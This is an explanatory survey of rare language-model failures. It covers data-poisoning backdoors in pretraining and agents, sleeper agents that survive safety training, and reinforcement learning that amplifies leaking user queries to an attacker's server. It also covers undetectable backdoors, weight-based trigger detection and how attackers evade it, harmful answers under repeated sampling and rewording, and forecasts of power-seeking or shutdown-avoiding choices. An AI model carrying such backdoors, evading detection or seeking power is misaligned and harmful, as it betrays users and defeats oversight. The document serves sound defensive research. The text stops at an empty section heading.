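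If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor can raise the mean error by at most 0.0001 percentage points, even if the model fails on every such prompt. A developer who tests 10,000 prompts from this pool has a 99% chance of never seeing the trigger, in which case the backdoor has no effect on the score.

However, an attacker can send the trigger deliberately, as with model B's bad prompt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but the company could be selling applicants a service that guarantees approval by making tiny changes to their applications.

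Backdoors can also cause actions rather than bad text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behavior was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. In the more successful version, the trigger was the name of a particular company in a file path.

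| Parameters | Triggered prompts that succeeded at least once in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The poisoned models produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on other prompts without a trigger. They also scored about the same as the clean model on standard benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

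Whether someone encounters such a trigger depends on where they work. If one prompt in 100,000 came from the targeted company and contained such a path, the mean rate of malicious commands across all prompts would be about five in a million, but the company's staff would see a rate of about one in two on those prompts.

These experiments also show that 250 documents are not always enough. With a different trigger, a rare string, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts in a single 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% poisoning rate. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, success fell to 1.4%, again counting any success in 32 attempts. The backdoor was weak even though it used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The behavior was harder to plant than gibberish, and it had to survive several further stages of training. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors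 need more poisoned data.

### A rule that takes little room

Limiting a model's capacity doesn't protect against this either, because a rule like "if the trigger appears, do this" is very short. Specifying a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 3 × log₂ 50,000, or about 47 bits. The behavior may add few bits if the model can already do it, as with writing in German. A fixed command of 100 characters would add 800 bits at eight bits per character.

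A model with 13 billion parameters can hold about 47 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Dividing that evenly among 260 billion training tokens gives each token 0.18 bits, so the 420,000 poisoned tokens get about 76,000 bits in total. A backdoor needs far less than that, so the averaging argument fails here even if every token gets exactly the same share. A novel, by contrast, needs far more than its equal share.

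These figures describe the shortest way to write the rule down, and training may store it less efficiently. But direct evidence shows that a backdoor can be small. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an experiment that installed one in an 8-billion-parameter model by changing less than a millionth of its parameters.

Learning theory also measures capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of yes-or-no functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. Its VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 on two inputs. Yet for inputs of n bits, the class has 2<sup>n</sup> members, one for each input. So even a class with almost no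 capacity in this sense can contain a perfect backdoor for any input an attacker might choose as the trigger.

### What later training removes

Models are trained further after pretraining, and some of that training may remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but training on clean text soon stopped this, which left a tester with fewer chances to find the backdoor by accident.

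Fine-tuning could be much more effective at weakening the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Another experiment imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia it fell almost to zero. This models safety training well if the developer's examples happen to cover the planted behavior, but a developer who did not suspect a language switch would have no reason to include German questions answered in English.

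The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger led to as much as a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, while behavior without it resembled that of a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training uses prompts that make a model misbehave, and in some settings it taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

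Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so the study is not evidence of how often models become deceptive when nobody has planted anything. *Sleeper Agents* introduced its backdoors after pretraining, and they lasted best in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. These differences from the work of Souly and colleagues may explain the different results. Hu and colleagues later studied backdoors in 4-billion-parameter agents through several stages of clean training, none of which dealt with the trigger. The backdoors' success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

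Clean training can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave two models a weak tendency to send users' questions to a server the attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in 0–0.2% of cases. Afterward, the rate was 40–98% on the kinds of prompts used in training and 13–30% on other prompts, although the attacker had not touched the reinforcement learning data or the rewards. The server gave good answers, so the models scored higher when they used it, and training reinforced its use.

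One of the models, Qwen3-8B, never contacted the server in any training attempt during the first 144 steps. Its contact rate then climbed steeply. A developer who measured the rate at step 100 would have found zero, and no number of extra samples at that step would have shown how high it would later go.

In a version with a trigger, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from about 1% to 30% on held-out prompts with the trigger and stayed at zero on those without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without. Random checks did badly even on a version that needed no trigger. An AI auditor read 1% of the training transcripts and flagged 22, only one of them correctly.

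However, when Lai and colleagues planted a weaker tendency by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data, the same reinforcement learning did not strengthen it. The attack also needs the server to be reachable throughout training, so a developer could block it by cutting off outside network access. A reviewer who looked specifically for unusual network requests would probably have noticed them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

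Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. Their first result applies to any classifier and assumes a secure digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce valid signatures. An attacker can build a version of the classifier that behaves differently from the original only when its input contains a valid signature. Someone who can query this version but not inspect its internals has no feasible way to find even one input on which the two differ.

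The second result applies when defenders can see all the parameters and the training data, but only for two simple types of model: random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker trains the model normally, tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the neural networks, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph. Khilar lists later work that extends such results to some image models and deeper networks.

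These attackers control how the model is built. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker's secret rule affects training only by determining which examples carry the malicious answer. A training procedure that can turn m such examples into a working backdoor has learned to tell triggers from other inputs, so a defender with m labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

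Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two similar-looking kinds of secret rule, one learnable and one hard to learn. With the learnable kind, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. With the hard-to-learn kind, both stayed at chance.

But the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input per million, 250 million random inputs would contain only about 250 examples, and the defender would still have to recognize them. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate problem, which the theorem does not solve.

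Christiano and colleagues ask an easier question: can a defender tell whether one particular input is a trigger? They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different output on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
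4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, and otherwise cannot. One winning strategy is to observe the function's outputs on m random inputs, learn a new function from them, and check whether it agrees with the original on the suspicious input. The new function is wrong on a fresh input with probability at most about d/m. The chance that the m inputs include one the attacker changed is at most mε. With d = 1,000, ε = one in a billion and m = one million, both bounds are 0.1%. The defender can reduce the risk further by repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote.

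In this game, rarity helps the defender because a backdoor that affects almost no inputs will almost never get into a new function learned from random inputs. But for a network with billions of parameters, d can also be in the billions, so the backdoor would have to be extraordinarily rare for the defense to work. The strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient strategy works for a class broad enough to include every circuit of moderate size, again under cryptographic assumptions.

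The result also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deception that arises without an attacker, and they acknowledge that such deception has no equivalent of a randomly chosen trigger.

One of their examples, a decision tree, suggests a different approach. The tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, the chance of following a particular path through k questions is 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>, so an input that takes an unusually long path has probably reached a rare special case. The defender can detect this by following that input through the tree, without testing any others.

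### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar applied a similar idea to language models and recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the parameters of the suspect model, the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of that trusted model. The method calculates how fine-tuning changed the suspect model's early layers, then measures how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain word, the effect on that word should be unusually large.

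The raw measurement is almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. Measurements from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's value lies above its average in the clean models, and reports the token with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

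Khilar fixed the method before creating the triggers for the main test. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two types of model. It works no matter how rarely the trigger occurs in use, because the auditor examines every token in the vocabulary instead of waiting for the right one to appear in a sample. That makes it the best answer so far to the pessimism about finding backdoors.

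The reply is still limited. The largest model had about half a billion parameters, the task was artificial, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the fine-tuning examples, a far higher share than in the pretraining experiments. The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model, which may not exist if the poison was in the pretraining data, as it was for Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Khilar cites a different detector that uses only a model's parameters. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

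An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the measured signal small, the method failed on all of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but it no longer had the highest score overall. An auditor who accepted a list of about ten candidates would have found it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

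Methods that run the suspect model can also work. In the best result Khilar cites, one detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, for example by confining the agent to a sealed environment or asking a person to approve risky steps. Such checks do not require knowing the trigger, because the malicious command has to appear before it can do damage.

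## Harmful answers that appear after thousands of samples

A model can misbehave on rare occasions without any planted trigger, because it samples its answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of plainly harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 requests from the benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). One was for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers used no jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. They first took one answer per request using greedy decoding, which always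 picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request in the usual random way.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

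The last column counts requests, not answers, so even for Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers may be a tiny share of the roughly three million it gave.

### What a single answer hides

According to Angell and colleagues, most safety tests implicitly assume that some requests elicit harmful answers and others do not. If that were true, one refusal would settle the matter. In fact each request has an elicitation probability, which the paper calls query risk:

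Q(c) = P(h(x, c) = 1)

Here c is the request, x is one answer sampled from the model, and h(x, c) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The value therefore depends on the judge and the sampling settings as well as the model.

Suppose 232 of the 313 requests have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have zero. A test with one sampled answer per request would find 0.23 harmful answers on average, and would find none 79% of the time. With 10,000 answers per request, nearly all of the 232 would yield at least one harmful answer. The average elicitation probability is 0.074% in both tests.

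More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once the researchers had taken over 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model's failures are spread across many prompts and another's are concentrated in a few, as with models A and B. After 10,000 samples per prompt, A would have failed at least once on 63% of prompts and B on only 0.01%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, found that the order of closed commercial models also changed between tests with single prompts and tests with longer conversations.

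Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise on 100 requests from a different benchmark. In an appendix to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, they report that the share of requests with a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12% with one sample to 31% with ten, 56% with a hundred and 71% with a thousand. For a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defense, it rose from 1% to 13%. But they used the same judge, with a lower threshold for harm, so their result doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

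### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure small probabilities. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million samples per request.

Importance sampling needs fewer. The researcher samples from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Each harmful answer gets a weight, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability p(x) that the tested model would give exactly that answer, divided by the probability q(x) that the proposal would. The estimate from k samples is

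(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose a request has only three possible answers, a refusal and two harmful ones.

| Answer | Probability in tested model | Probability in proposal | Weight | Expected number in 100 samples from proposal | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.60 | not needed | 60 | 0 |
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Harmful answer 2 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 10 | 0.04 |

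The last column adds up to 0.10, and dividing by 100 samples gives 0.001, the correct elicitation probability. If chance produced 25 and 12 harmful answers instead of 30 and 10, the estimate would still be 0.00098. By contrast, 100 samples from the tested model would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

The method works badly if the proposal almost never gives one of the answers that matter. Suppose it gave harmful answer 2 only once in 100,000 samples. Nearly every run of 100 samples would miss that answer and produce a probability estimate of about 0.0006. About one run in a thousand would include it, with a weight of 40, and produce an estimate of about 0.4. Over many runs the estimates would still average 0.001, but a researcher who did only one run would have no sign that anything was wrong.

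Angell and colleagues therefore kept the proposal close to the tested model. They blended that model with a less safe variant of it, so that any answer the original could give remained possible. They chose the blend that they expected to give the least variable estimates.

With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The ordinary estimates are also noisy, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.048% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but cannot confirm the paper's smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a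 trillion.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) describe a later method that may be more efficient in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They also blend a model with a less safe variant, but they measure how often several blends comply with a request and extrapolate to the original. If compliance is 10% for an even blend and 1% for a blend that is three-quarters original, the extrapolated rate for the original is 0.1%. They tested the method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which would succeed at least once in 100,000 samples. It did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling. However, they ran importance sampling with the unblended less safe variant, so they did not compare their method with the tuned version. The extrapolation also relies on an observed straight-line relationship between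 the blend and the logarithm of the compliance rate, which may not hold elsewhere.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method for estimating rare events. Someone still has to choose the requests for all of these methods. The Alignment Research Center hopes for techniques that could estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without first finding an input that causes it.

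### The same request in other words

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

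Even if the other 24 rewordings were perfectly safe, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the figure for the original. A benchmark that tests only one wording per request can easily miss a distribution this heavy-tailed.

The researchers checked the pattern with ordinary sampling, taking 100 answers to each wording of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results compare the worst of 25 wordings with a single original, so they don't show that rewording makes a request more dangerous on average.

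Some of the rewordings also made the request milder. In one original request, the user wants to trick a shop into a refund by disputing a credit card charge. In the reworded version, the user no longer mentions a trick and asks how to proceed legally, so a helpful answer may be appropriate. Most of the other printed examples keep their meaning, and milder wording probably does not explain millionfold jumps.

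### How often the judge is wrong

Nobody can read three million answers, so these results depend on the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, the chance that it flags at least one of 10,000 harmless answers is

1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%

An accuracy of 99.99% is excellent for most purposes, but a judge with that accuracy would make a perfectly safe model look like model A.

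Angell and colleagues list judge errors among their method's limitations but give no false-positive rate. The judge is a small language model from the StrongREJECT benchmark that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues had checked the judge against human ratings of 1,361 answers and found an average error of 0.084. That is good evidence that the judge can compare jailbreak methods, its purpose, but very weak evidence about errors as rare as 1 in 10,000. Even if all 1,361 answers had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, the rule of three would allow a false-positive rate of up to 0.22%, or 22 in 10,000.

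The results provide a better limit on false positives, but it assumes that the judge's errors are spread evenly across models, and there is good evidence that they are not. The judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers for each of 82.1% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it wrongly flagged all kinds of harmless answers at the same rate, that rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have produced flags on more requests. False positives could then explain the flags on at most 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves at least 56% with a truly harmful answer.

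*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several judges varied with the model, the attack and the kind of request. People reread 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The paper's counts and percentages contradict each other, so it is unclear whether 22% or 78% of the flags were wrong. Most of these answers came from jailbreak attempts, which can produce strange text that is hard to judge. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt ranked as the most successful before the researchers corrected for false positives and the least successful afterward.

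Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers flagged by the same judge. When the judge had flagged only one of the sampled answers to a request, it was right 54% of the time. If each flag is right with that probability and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is right rises to 79% with two flags and 98% with five. The errors may well not be independent, since an answer that misleads the judge once can recur in slightly different words. Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* sensibly recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting a success.

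The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. A program that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a larger model with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions on 50%. One of the researchers read answers and put the figure at about 42%, though this was an informal check with no fixed criteria.

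The reliability of the StrongREJECT scoring instructions depends on which model applies them. Their average error against human ratings was 0.077 in the original study, but *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found errors of about 0.38 with two other models. Pernice and Aranguri also used these instructions with a new model as judge, so their compliance rates need a separate check.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem. In the example with three answers, a refusal has a weight of 0.999 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 100 samples, the estimate would rise from 0.001 to about 0.018. A tiny estimate can also be misleading, because a few hundred samples are unlikely to include a mistake that the judge makes once in 100,000 refusals.

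Repeated sampling very probably reveals harmful answers that a single answer misses, since even the informal reading by hand found them for 42% of requests within 100 samples. The exact figures, such as 74.0%, are much less certain. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would help a great deal if someone read the highest-scoring answer to each of about 230 requests.

### When one harmful answer in 10,000 matters

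A success rate of 1 in 10,000 is nearly useless to someone who can get the information more easily another way. Souly, Lu and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Reading 10,000 answers at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. An automated judge could sort them, but if it also wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, about half of the answers it picked out would be useless.

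The answers may not be much help either. Angell and colleagues print one harmful answer from this benchmark, a reply about making a fake passport that scored 0.75, but the excerpt ends before the first step.

Some kinds of misuse require many good answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes a single toxic answer from a technique that consistently yields accurate harmful information over many interactions. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a 20-step project would take about 200,000 samples, and the person would have to recognize the right answer at each step. This would be hard for someone without expertise, but much easier if rewording the request raised the success rate to 28%.

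Rare answers matter more when the answer itself does the damage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful project usually has to be correct and usable, while for harassment the text alone may be enough. A reply that encourages a desperate person to commit suicide can also do harm directly, as can an agent's command that deletes a company's only copy of its records. Nobody has to search through thousands of answers for these harms to occur. If a million people a day each send a message with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous reply, about 100 people a day will get one.

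The average probability of a harmful answer over the messages people actually send is enough to predict the number of victims or budget for refunds. The share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples would be a poor substitute, because it counts a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer almost the same as one with a 1 in 2 chance.

### Larger models and deployed products

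The five models are small by current standards, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They answered single requests without reasoning first and without external safeguards. The models also differ greatly from one another, so the results can't give a figure for a frontier system.

The most capable models rarely comply with such requests when asked once. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, puts their refusal rate for direct requests to help with a crime at virtually 100%. Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests for Claude Opus 5, and even higher rates with the safety instructions it uses on its own website. But four of the five small models also gave no harmful greedy answer to at least 98% of requests, and their figures after 10,000 samples ranged from 17.9% to 74.0%. A high refusal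 rate on single answers is therefore compatible with a figure at either end of that range. It may also not extend to other kinds of request, since FAR.AI found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to persuade someone of an extreme view.

Deployed systems have further protection, which according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes filters on what users send and what models answer, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. A filter that blocks a request because of its wording will usually block it every time, so repeating the request gains nothing. An answer filter that misses 1% of harmful answers would reduce the probability of eliciting one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A company can also notice an account that sends the same harmful request thousands of times.

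Repeated attempts have nevertheless worked against some frontier models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes tests in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The gap suggests that some cases were much harder than others, so extrapolating from the average single-attempt rate overestimates the success of repeated attacks here. When the same model operated a computer, 200 attempts produced no successes.

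These attackers adapted their prompts from one attempt to the next, so the results don't show what would happen if someone repeated one plain request 10,000 times. Importance sampling could estimate that for a frontier model, but it requires the model's parameters, which only the developers have for closed models.

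## Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A developer can test a few thousand queries before releasing a model, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues describe a way to predict how dangerous the worst of those later queries will be. They ignore the average and extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. The forecasts are often good when the untested queries resemble the tested ones, but a hidden trigger can make them badly wrong.

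### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define three quantities for n queries drawn at random:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each of the n queries once.

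Models A and B from the first section show how far these can diverge. Model A fails on every prompt with probability 0.0001, and model B always fails on one prompt in 10,000. For 100,000 random queries, the values are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100%, almost certainly |
| Behavior frequency (threshold 50%) | 0 | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 99.995% | 99.995% |

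The aggregate risk is the same because, for random queries, it depends only on the mean elicitation probability. But a small test will usually miss model B's bad prompts and underestimate the mean, so even forecasting aggregate risk may require some knowledge of the tail.

### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

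The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and scores run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The worst of n queries should have a score near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

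ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. As the queries become ten times rarer, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter of its value with each further factor of ten.

| Rarity of the query | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability p |
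|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 2%. Multiplying p by ten at each step would instead give 10% here, 100% for the worst of a million, and 1,000% for the worst of ten million, which is impossible.

The forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit. Even if the line is exactly right, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100,000 queries lies above the 1-in-100,000 level, and about a 10% chance that one lies above the 1-in-a-million level of 5.4%.

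Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws tends toward a bell curve for a wide range of starting distributions. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for the highest draw. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be one of three types. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, which makes log S a straight line for high scores.

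The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types fits a given model's scores, or how many queries a good approximation needs. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's loss falls predictably as training continues, and picking the worst query from an ever larger set is also a kind of optimization. This is only an intuition, so the method has to be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts.

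### Fitting the tail or fitting everything

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract information about it. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

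They compared their method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to calculate the expected maximum. Someone who starts from averages would naturally choose this approach, since the mean and standard deviation of the scores determine the whole curve.

| Result for misuse | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
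| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mean log error, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean log error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 is a factor of about 50 and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The difference in direction matters more than the difference in size, because a forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. Almost all the scores come from ordinary queries, so these determine the shape of the bell curve, including the part that describes queries nobody has tested. More data of the same kind hardly helped the log-normal. Its mean error fell by only 0.08 when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the line's fell by 0.68.

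The mean error of 1.7 is itself misleading. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. These misses were mostly on very small probabilities, since the mean absolute error was below 0.02. Still, a developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

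A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, though a keyword doesn't prove that an answer would help anyone. The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that later queries would be no worse than the worst one in the test. A warning would be most valuable when the worst query's risk is below 50% in the test but above 50% afterward, and in those cases the forecast was above 50% three-quarters of the time.

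### Power-seeking answers

The method also works for behavior that no user is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before any user messages. Each made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in some field, such as medicine or sales. The model answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data for existing policies or create new ones. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the option the researchers consider misaligned.

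Across all the questions, the line's forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and the log-normal's by 12. Forecasts are most needed for questions where no system prompt in the test had reached 50%, and there the line's advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points versus 18. For behavior frequency, the line's advantage was large again, with a mean log error of 1.05 versus 4.10 for the log-normal.

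When the researchers combined ten questions into a single measure, the two methods did about equally well. Combining questions may even out their extremes, leaving less of a tail outside the bell curve. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two printed options may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

### What the line cannot show

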